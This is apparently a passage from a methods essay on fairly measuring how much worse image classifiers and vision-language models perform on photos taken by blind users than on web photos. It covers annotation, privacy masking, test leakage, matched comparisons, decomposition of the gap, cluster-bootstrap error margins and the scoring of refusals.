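$$P = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

If three workers label a photo independently and each is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. On a blurred photo where each worker is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, hardly better than a single worker. If each worker is right less than half the time, voting makes the label worse. Collecting more votes on photos where the first three disagree would help, as would publishing the separate votes so that others can see which labels are doubtful.

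Object names also need care because they can overlap, as they do in ORBIT. Massiceti and colleagues grouped ORBIT's names by the meaning of their nouns and corrected the groups by hand, but only to summarise the dataset. The groups would make poor test labels, because one contains "tablets", "pill bottle" and "money", and AirPods appear in two. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* used 92 groups for 1,069 of the videos. A test should keep the owner's words, which an app for finding belongings needs, along with a checked common name for comparison with web photos.

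### The object the user asked about

VizWiz-Classification counts a prediction as correct if it matches any listed object in the photo. If someone photographs a jar on a kitchen counter to find out what is in it, the prediction "plate" is correct as long as a plate is in view and on the list, even though it doesn't tell the person what the jar contains.

This rule makes blind users' photos look easier to classify than they are. Accepting only one label, chosen by an annotator, can penalise a reasonable answer. It's better to record both the thing the person wanted to know about (the target) and every other listed object. A model can then get one score for naming the target and another for naming anything present.

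Annotators can often identify the target from the user's question. Gurari and colleagues found that 84% of the photos in their captioning dataset came with a question. For the rest, annotators can mark the most prominent object, as Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari did when they reviewed photos, but they should record that this label is a guess about what the photographer wanted.

Correctly naming the object in a photo may not answer the user's question. Gurari and colleagues took 24,842 questions that workers could answer from the photo, and found that at least one of the five human captions contained the most common answer for 33% of them. The true share is higher, because the check required exactly the same words, but many users clearly wanted something that a general description leaves out. Object labels are enough to test a classifier, but to test an assistant, annotators also have to record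 the answer to the question, as Garg and colleagues did when they noted each product's brand and variety.

### What sighted people can identify

If sighted people can't tell what a photo shows either, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model. A test therefore needs a human ceiling, the share of photos that sighted people classify correctly when given the same photos and task as the model.

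VizWiz has a rough version of this, because the five workers who captioned each photo could call it unrecognisable instead.

| Workers who called the photo unrecognisable | Share of photos |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 31.5% |
| At least 2 | 14.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.9% |
| At least 4 | 5.3% |
| All 5 | 2.2% |

The share of photos counted as "impossible" ranges from 2% to 31%, depending on how many votes the researchers require. A paper that leaves out unrecognisable photos should state its rule for doing so.

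Suppose a model gets 60% of all the photos right, and 15% of the photos are unrecognisable. If it fails on every unrecognisable photo, it is right on 60 / 85, or 71%, of the others. The 60% figure is closer to what a user would experience, and the 71% figure is better for judging the model. Deleting the unrecognisable photos would make the 60% figure impossible to calculate. Some of those photos may also turn out to be recognisable, since a program can pick up differences in a dark image that a person can't see on a screen.

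The ceiling also depends on what people have to identify. Garg and colleagues report that Davis and colleagues examined 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages and found only 46% legible. For a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Many of the illegible photos may still have clearly shown a pill bottle, so a model could classify them correctly even if nobody could tell which pills were inside.

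Annotators should therefore answer separate questions about the object and the details. A record for one photo might look like this (the example is invented):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| User's question | "Which tablets are these?" |
| Target | pill bottle |
| Other listed objects | mug, plate |
| Workers who named the target correctly | 5 of 5 |
| Workers who read the drug's name correctly | 1 of 5 |

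The last two entries count correct answers, not workers who felt able to answer. Researchers can't make this distinction with VizWiz, because its labels are what sighted people thought they saw. If five workers all mistake a tin of pears for peaches, the label is peaches. Researchers can count such mistakes if they use ORBIT's method or labels made by someone holding the object.

The workers must not see the captions or a list of suggestions unless the model gets them too. They should also do the same task on the web photos, because people don't reach 100% accuracy on those either.

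### Private content and consent

Blind people's photos can contain private content because they can't easily check what else is in the frame, and sometimes because the private content is what they need to know about. In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues estimate that about 12% of 44,799 VizWiz photos contain private content. They marked 8,862 private regions in 5,537 photos. Faces were the most common private objects, and most of the private text was on papers, computer screens and letters. When two experts each checked the same 250 photos for private content, they agreed on 90% of them, so a single reviewer would miss some cases.

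Of the private photos, 1,403 came with a question, and 62% of those questions were about the private content. The share was 83% for pill bottles and pill boxes, 98% for pregnancy tests, and about 19% for faces. A face in the background can usually be covered without affecting the answer, but covering the print on a pill bottle hides the information the user took the photo to get.

The researchers traced each private region, cut it out, and had a program fill the hole with invented content that matched the surroundings. They made a second version with a plain fill. They also cut holes of the same shapes in photos without private content, so that a model couldn't learn that a hole means something private.

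Masking changes how models behave. Gurari and colleagues trained a network to detect private photos and tested it on the originals. Its average precision, which is 100% if the network ranks every private photo above all the others, was about 80% after training on the originals and 68.5% after training on the masked, filled-in versions. When they ran their networks on both versions of the test photos, the two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.70 and 0.89. Masked photos are therefore a usable but imperfect substitute for the originals in this task, and object recognition needs its own check. Researchers who hold the originals could run several models on both versions before release and publish the difference in accuracy.

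Leaving out private photos also makes the test set less representative of what blind users photograph. The captioning dataset excluded the masked photos, so VizWiz-Classification, which is drawn from it, lacks them too. It has a "pill bottle" category, but prescription bottles showing a patient's name are probably missing. The effect on the accuracy gap is hard to predict because nobody has measured whether private photos are harder to classify than others.

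Volunteers could photograph props, such as a prescription label with an invented name. This protects their privacy without altering the photo, although staged photos are somewhat less realistic than those from real requests.

VizWiz and ORBIT also asked for consent differently. The VizWiz app's terms allowed photos to be released as datasets after personal information was removed, but users may have accepted those terms without reading them closely. ORBIT's participants had to confirm that their videos could become part of an open dataset. They could delete videos in the app during collection and withdraw later. The app never stored sound, and researchers sent back videos that showed other people or had a name in the label. Checking 100 videos took about an hour. A new project should budget for that work and tell participants that it can't recall copies others have already downloaded.

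### Test photos in training data

Anyone can download these photos. *VizWiz v1.0 dataset (Answering Visual Questions from Blind People)* contains 20,000 training, 3,173 validation and 8,000 further photos with their questions. ORBIT has been public since April 2021 under a licence that allows commercial use. A model released since then may have been trained on the test photos, with or without their labels, so its score may partly reflect memorization of them.

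Leakage can make the accuracy gap look too small, if a model has trained on the blind users' photos, or too large, if it has trained on the web photos. The web photos are at least as likely to be in its training data, since they came from the internet.

Researchers can search open training sets such as LAION directly for copies of the test photos. They should compare embeddings, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for CLIP, because a search for identical files misses resized or cropped copies.

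Most companies don't publish their training data, so any evidence that their models trained on test data has to come from scores. VizWiz-Classification allows one such check, because 1,753 of its photos come from a part of VizWiz whose annotations, including quality labels, were held back. A model that learned from the public annotations should do better on the other 7,147 photos. At an accuracy of around 60%, a difference of about 3 points would be more than expected by chance. This check can't detect whether a model learned from the photos without their annotations.

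A stronger check is to collect new photos in the same way after the model's release. The new photos may happen to be harder, so an older model that can't have seen either set serves as a control:

$$L = (A_{\text{public}} - A_{\text{fresh}})_{\text{new model}} - (A_{\text{public}} - A_{\text{fresh}})_{\text{old model}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and $L$ estimates how many points the new model gains from having seen the public photos. If the new model scores 80% on public photos and 72% on fresh ones, it drops 8 points. If the old model scores 55% and 52%, it drops 3, so $L$ is 5 points. The estimate is rough because harder photos can also lower the accuracy of a strong model and a weak one by different amounts.

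Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari score entries on an evaluation server, which lets a test's makers keep the labels private. This protects the test less if the photos are already public. A better test would keep the photos private too and publish only the instructions, a small sample and the results. Outsiders would then have more trouble spotting labelling mistakes, so the organisers could release part of the set each year and replace it with new photos.

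Holding photos back would also ease the privacy problem, since the organisers could leave a prescription label unmasked if the photographer agreed. They could run a downloadable model on their own computers. To test a model such as GPT-4.1, though, they would have to send the photos to OpenAI. The company would need to agree not to keep the photos or train on them, and the photographers would need to consent to sharing them with it.

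## How should the scores be compared?

Any difference between the two tests can affect the accuracy gap, so they should differ only in their photos. Both should use the same object categories, list of possible answers, prompts, cropping and resizing method, and rule for what counts as correct.

### Matching the task

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's benchmark of 100 classifiers gave an average gap of 35.9 percentage points, but the scores it compared came from tests with different conditions. The next table lists the differences, including the number of possible answers.

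| Part of the task | ImageNet | VizWiz-Classification | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in the photos | 1,000 | 200, mostly household objects | Larger, if household objects are harder |
| Possible answers | 1,000 | Not stated | Smaller if 200, larger if 1,000 |
| Right answers per photo | 1 | 1 to 5 | Smaller |
| Photos per category | 50 | 4 to 1,311 | Smaller, because the most common objects were easier |

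The number of categories a classifier can choose from affects its score, but the researchers don't say whether it could still pick one of the 800 ImageNet categories that VizWiz-Classification leaves out. If it couldn't, it had fewer ways to be wrong on blind users' photos than on ImageNet. If it could, some reasonable answers counted as errors. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, but VizWiz-Classification includes only "laptop". A classifier that calls every such computer a notebook would be right about half the time on ImageNet and never on blind users' photos.

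These distortions run in both directions, so the matched gap could be above or below 35.9 points. Anyone who can run the classifiers could find out:

1. Use only the 10,000 ImageNet validation photos that belong to the 200 categories.
2. On both sides, ignore the classifier's scores for the other 800 categories.
3. On both sides, accept any of the 200 categories that is visible in the photo. Kisel and colleagues' new labels for ImageNet's validation photos probably cover most of these categories.
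4. Compute the accuracy for each category, then average over the categories, so that mugs count equally on both sides.

A category with only four photos makes that average noisy, so it may be better to drop the rarest categories from both sides.

Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP the same number of options for every dataset, but the objects and their names still differed between datasets. Existing photos would allow a closer match. At least 19 of VizWiz-Classification's categories are also COCO categories once synonyms such as "television" and "tv" are matched. They include umbrella, backpack, banana, pizza, toaster, microwave, laptop and vase. CLIP could choose among the same 19 names for photos from both datasets. This test would not measure accuracy on objects outside the shared categories, such as white canes or soup tins, but it would rule out differences in the labels as an explanation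 for the gap.

Vision-language models need the same prompt and settings for the benchmark photos as for the blind users' photos. Garg and colleagues collected one caption per photo from each model and set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 1.0. A second run would therefore produce somewhat different captions. They found that changing the temperature made little difference to how well the models identified products, but when scores differ by only two or three points, the comparison should average several runs.

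The gap also has to be reported with the two accuracies it is calculated from, because a smaller gap doesn't always mean higher accuracy on blind users' photos. Among the 100 classifiers, the one with the smallest gap (15.7 points) was the least accurate on those photos.

### The same objects, photographed by blind and sighted people

Even when the categories match, COCO and VizWiz show different objects, such as different toasters, and one set may be easier to recognise. In the strictest comparison, blind and sighted people photograph the same objects in the same place, so any difference in accuracy must come from how they took the photos.

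The closest thing to such a study is *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers* (Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues, 2017). Eight blind people and two sighted people photographed 15 packaged foods and drinks with an iPhone 6, in a room without daylight. Each person took about 30 photos of every product to train a recogniser. They then took five test photos of each, one at a time, with the products in shuffled order and a random side facing up. For each person, the researchers adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet, using 20 of that person's own photos per product, and tested it on that person's test photos.

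The recognisers were right 76.0% of the time on average for the blind participants, and 99.6% and 96.9% of the time for the two sighted ones. The 99.6% came from one of the researchers, who knew how the network worked and deliberately kept the photos nearly identical. The other sighted participant is a fairer comparison, with a gap of about 21 points.

That figure is very uncertain. The eight blind participants' scores ranged from 50.7% to 92%, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, so the margin of error on their average is about 11 points either way. There was also only one ordinary sighted participant to compare them with.

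The study also doesn't measure a zero-shot gap, because poor photos affected the training as well as the test. One participant held the phone high and slightly tilted, and none of that person's training photos of Diet Coke contained the can. Kacorri and colleagues also tested recognisers trained on the sighted people's photos. For six of the eight blind participants, these did worse than recognisers trained on 20 of the participant's own photos per product. Scores on the same test photos can therefore depend on who took the training photos. A zero-shot model would avoid this, since it isn't trained on either group's photos.

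A researcher could first try the comparison on *TEgO* (2019), a public dataset of smartphone photos that one blind person and one sighted person took of 19 objects. According to *Few-shot target-driven instance detection based on open-vocabulary object detection models* (2024), the test photos vary in clutter, flash and indoor lighting, so the researcher could compare scores on the two people's photos under each condition.

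*Hand-Priming in Object Localization for Assistive Egocentric Vision* (2020) reports separate results for the blind and the sighted photographer, but they measure how well a model located the object in the photo, not how well it named the object. One model's predicted boxes overlapped the true ones by 0.75 on average for the blind photographer and 0.73 for the sighted one, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers trained and tested the model separately on each person's photos, so it could adapt to each person's habits.

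Comparing one blind photographer with one sighted photographer can't separate the effect of blindness from the habits of two individuals. In Kacorri and colleagues' results, the gap from the typical sighted participant was 5 points for the most successful blind participant and 46 points for the least successful, so a single pair could be misleading.

A better study would need many more people. If accuracy varied between participants as much as it did in 2017, having about 75 blind participants would reduce the margin of error on their average to 3 points. Zero-shot scores may vary less, because they wouldn't reflect differences in training photos. The blind participants should not know what each object is before photographing it, and the objects should include tins and white canes as well as mugs.

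If blind and sighted people photograph the same objects, the comparison can't measure the effect of which objects each group usually photographs. A white cane, for example, is equally rare in CLIP's training data whoever takes the picture. The paired result would show how much accuracy depends on the photographer, but measuring how often an app gives the right answer would still require a test on photos from everyday use.

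### Splitting the gap into two parts

Blind users' photos are more often flawed than web photos, which can lower a model's score. The model may also do worse on them than on web photos of the same quality. Kitagawa decomposition, a method used in demography, separates these two effects.

Here is an invented example:

| Photos | Share clear | Accuracy on clear photos | Accuracy on flawed photos | Overall accuracy |
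|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photos | 95% | 80% | 60% | 79.0% |
| Blind users' photos | 40% | 72% | 55% | 61.8% |

The overall gap is 17.2 points. Let $s_k$ be the share of photos of kind $k$ (here, clear or flawed) and $a_k$ the accuracy on that kind, with $W$ for web photos and $B$ for blind users' photos. Then

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\sum_k \left(s_k^W - s_k^B\right)\frac{a_k^W + a_k^B}{2}}_{\text{mix of photos}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{s_k^W + s_k^B}{2}\left(a_k^W - a_k^B\right)}_{\text{accuracy within each kind}}$$

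The share of clear photos differs by 55 percentage points between the two sources. Averaged across the sources, accuracy is 76% on clear photos and 57.5% on flawed ones, a difference of 18.5 points. The different mix of clear and flawed photos therefore accounts for 0.55 × 18.5, or about 10.2 points, of the gap in accuracy.

The model is 8 points less accurate on blind users' clear photos than on the benchmark's, and 5 points less accurate on their flawed ones. Weighting these differences by the average shares of clear and flawed photos (67.5% and 32.5%) gives 0.675 × 8 + 0.325 × 5, so lower accuracy within each kind accounts for 7.0 points of the gap.

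Averaging the accuracies from the two sources is a convention, and other choices give slightly different answers. The mix accounts for 11.0 points if we use only the web accuracies, and 9.35 points if we use only the accuracies for blind users' photos. The second figure is the most useful for someone building a camera guide. If guidance made 95% of blind users' photos clear and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise from 61.8% to about 71%, and the rest of the gap would remain.

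The split doesn't show what caused the 7.0 points, which could come from unusual objects or confusing labels. They could also come from the photos themselves. "Flawed" covers both slight and severe blur, so blind users' flawed photos may be worse than flawed web photos. Dividing the photos more finely, for example by object type and severity of flaw, shifts some of the 7.0 points to the part of the gap explained by the mix of photos. The formula stays the same, but some groups may become too small to measure accuracy reliably.

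Two conditions have to hold before anyone can use the method on real scores:

- The same annotators have to label flaws in both sets of photos. Neither Massiceti and colleagues nor Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari had flaw labels for their web photos, so their gaps can't be split properly.
- Each photo has to belong to exactly one kind. VizWiz-Classification's clean and flawed groups overlap, so researchers would have to separate them first.

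### Getting the margin of error right

The usual margin of error is based on the assumption that the photos are independent, which is a poor assumption for ORBIT's video frames because so many come from the same person.

For an accuracy near 50%, the 93,698 ORBIT Clean frames in the regression by Massiceti and colleagues would give a margin of 0.3 points if each were separate evidence. To allow for frames from the same person, researchers can use

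$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ the number of frames, $m$ the average number of frames per person and $\rho$ the within-person correlation. The correlation is 0 if two frames from one person are no more alike in whether the model gets them right than frames from two different people. It is 1 if the model always gets all of a person's frames right or all of them wrong.

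ORBIT lists 67 people, so $m$ is about 1,400. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the bracket is about 71, and the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{71}$, from 0.3 points to 2.7. The 93,698 frames then give about as much precision as 1,300 independent photos.

The correlation of 0.05 is a reasonable assumption. The spread of scores among Kacorri and colleagues' eight blind participants implies a correlation of roughly 0.08, though each person had a separately trained recogniser, which probably increased it. For ORBIT, a correlation of 0.01 would give a margin of 1.2 points, and 0.20 would give 5.4. All of these margins are too small if a few people contributed most of the frames.

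With 67 people and a correlation of 0.05 between frames from the same person, the margin of error would stay at about 2.7 points no matter how many more frames each person filmed. Halving it would take about four times as many people.

A smaller collection from more people can therefore be more informative. VizWiz users asked 72,205 questions, or about 6.5 per person. With the same correlation and that many photos per person, a score on the 8,900 photos in VizWiz-Classification would have a margin of about 1.2 points, less than half of ORBIT's. Heavy users of the app would make that margin somewhat larger.

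In practice it is easier to resample the data by person than to estimate the correlation:

1. From the 67 people, draw 67 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Use all the frames from each person drawn, and compute the accuracy.
3. Resample the web photos too, by uploader if that is known, and compute the gap.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the range to report.

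This procedure, a cluster bootstrap, needs no value for $\rho$ and allows for people who contributed unequal amounts. It works badly with only a few people, because resampling them can't show how much a new photographer might differ from them. It also requires a code linking each photo to its photographer. A dataset's makers can release random codes without revealing who anyone is.

The gap between the two scores is less certain than either score. If the margins of error are 2.7 points for blind users' photos and 1.0 for web photos, the margin for the gap is $\sqrt{2.7^2 + 1.0^2}$, or 2.9 points. Comparisons between two models on the same photos are usually more precise, because a hard photo tends to be hard for both. Researchers should compute the difference between the models for each person who took photos, then resample those people to estimate the margin of error.

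Testing more models on the same photos adds little independent evidence, because a label too blurred for one model is likely to be too blurred for the others. Garg and colleagues' combined regression treats 7,436 captions as separate observations, but they come from four models captioning the same 1,859 photos.

### Scores for each group, and how to weight them

An overall accuracy depends on how many photos of each kind are in the test. Researchers should report accuracy for each kind separately, then combine the results with weights that reflect actual use:

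$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

Here $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the photos people take. The weights should come from a random sample of unfiltered photos.

In Garg and colleagues' product test, GPT-4.1 was right on 98.5% of the clear photos and 74.9% of the flawed ones, or 84% overall. The overall figure means little by itself because the researchers left out photos of middling quality. Of the 14,398 photos that remained after their first filters, 18% met the standard for clear, 38% met the standard for flawed, and 44% met neither. Accuracy weighted by these shares would be about 90% if the middling photos were as easy as the clear ones, and about 79% if they were as hard as the flawed ones. Both estimates assume that products are equally common in all three groups.

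Scores grouped by flaw should separate photos with one flaw from photos with several. A single figure for "blurred photos" mixes photos that are only blurred with photos that are also sideways and half out of the frame. Garg and colleagues list each common combination separately, and their figures show that which model is better can depend on the user. GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash overall, but on photos that were both blurred and rotated, it was right 57.3% of the time and Gemini 66.7%. If half of a user's photos were clear and the other half were both blurred and rotated, the expected accuracy would be 78% with GPT-4.1 and 81% with Gemini. The difference on the blurred and rotated photos is only 7 out of 75, though, so it would need confirming before anyone used it to choose an app.

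Object types need separate scores for the same reason. Assistive objects make up only about 11% of ORBIT's labels, so an overall average barely shows CLIP's weakness on them.

Scores for each user show whether the average is typical of individual users. The 76.0% average accuracy in Kacorri and colleagues' study includes people for whom the recogniser nearly always worked and one for whom it failed about half the time. A report could give the median and 10th-percentile accuracy across users. With eight participants, it is better to print all eight scores.

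The weights can reasonably reflect harm as well as frequency. People may photograph soup tins far more often than medicines, but a mistake about a medicine can do much more harm. A score that uses both should appear beside the one based on frequency alone, with the weights listed so that readers can change them.

### Wrong answers, refusals and new photos

Ordinary accuracy scores a confident mistake the same as a refusal to answer. A test should instead count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and record whether each refusal came with a request for a new photo.

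Raising the confidence required for an answer can make most models refuse more often. In this invented example, a model is tested on 100 photos at three confidence thresholds. Each right answer earns 1 point, and each refusal loses 0.2 points for the time it takes to try again. The last two columns show the total if a wrong answer loses 1 point or 5.

| Photos answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers | Total if a mistake costs 1 | Total if a mistake costs 5 |
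|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 40 | −80 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 44 | −20 |
| 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 40 | 16 |

The middle setting is best if mistakes do little harm, as might be the case with soup, but medicines call for the most cautious setting because mistakes with them are dangerous. A single accuracy figure can't show which setting suits which use, so researchers should plot accuracy against the share of photos the classifier answers.

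Refusals can also hide the accuracy gap. Suppose the model at its most cautious setting answers 95 of 100 web photos taken by sighted people and gets 87 right, which is an accuracy of 91.6% when it answers. On 100 photos taken by blind users, it answers 60 and gets 54 right, or 90%. The gap is 1.6 points among answered photos but 33 points among all photos (87% against 54%). Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the problem had been solved.

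Real models already answer some questions wrongly and refuse to answer others. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app gave right answers to at most 67% of all the questions users asked and at most 75% of the questions it answered.

A cut-off chosen on web photos may also work badly for the objects blind people own. Massiceti and colleagues tested OWL-ViT, a detector built on CLIP that draws a box around whatever object the user names. They used 90 images of assistive objects and 90 of everyday ones. When the box was right, the detector's average confidence was 0.084 for everyday objects but 0.016 for assistive ones. When the box was wrong, average confidence was 0.008 for both. With a cut-off of 0.03, an app would probably reject most of the correct boxes around canes and Braille displays while keeping most of those around everyday objects. The objects were the same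 hand-picked ones as in the DALL-E 2 test, so the exact figures may not hold for other objects.

Researchers should check whether a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on benchmark photos and on photos taken by blind users. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Quality agnostic image captioning to safely assist people* (2023) describes a check of this kind on images with different levels of noise. For blind users, the check should use real photos and report results separately for each flaw and object type.

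Refusing to identify an object and asking for a new photo is the right response if sighted people couldn't identify it either. If they could, a refusal wastes the user's time. To distinguish these cases, the test's labels should record whether sighted people could identify the object in each photo.

A test that scores requests for new photos must also let people take them. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) describes an experiment with an app that sometimes answered "Don't know". To avoid that answer, participants changed the viewpoint, the background or the size of the object in the picture, often by turning the object or the camera. A fixed set of photos can't capture this, because each new photo depends on the app's last answer.

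On their second try at the same task, participants decided faster but noticed about the same proportion of the app's errors. They were also less certain whether the app's answer was right, mainly because it gave inconsistent answers for similar objects. A test that allows retakes should therefore record whether the answer changes from one photo to the next, as well as whether the last answer is right.

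Such a test is best scored per object rather than per photo. For each object, researchers can record whether the person had the right answer within two minutes, how many photos it took, and whether the person ended up believing a wrong answer. Sighted participants should do the same task with the same app, so that the measured gap between the two groups includes the extra time blind users spend.

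### A checklist for reporting the gap

- Give both accuracies, the gap in percentage points, and the number of photos and photographers on each side.
- State the categories, possible answers, prompts, image preparation and scoring rule, and point out anything that differs between the two sides.
- If both sets have flaw labels from the same annotators, split the gap into the mix of photos and the accuracy within each kind.
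- Resample by person to get the margin of error.
- Report accuracy by combination of flaws, by object type and by user, and publish the weights behind any overall score.
- Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals over all photos, including those that sighted people couldn't identify.
- Release each model's answer to each photo, with a random code for the photographer, so that others can score the results differently.
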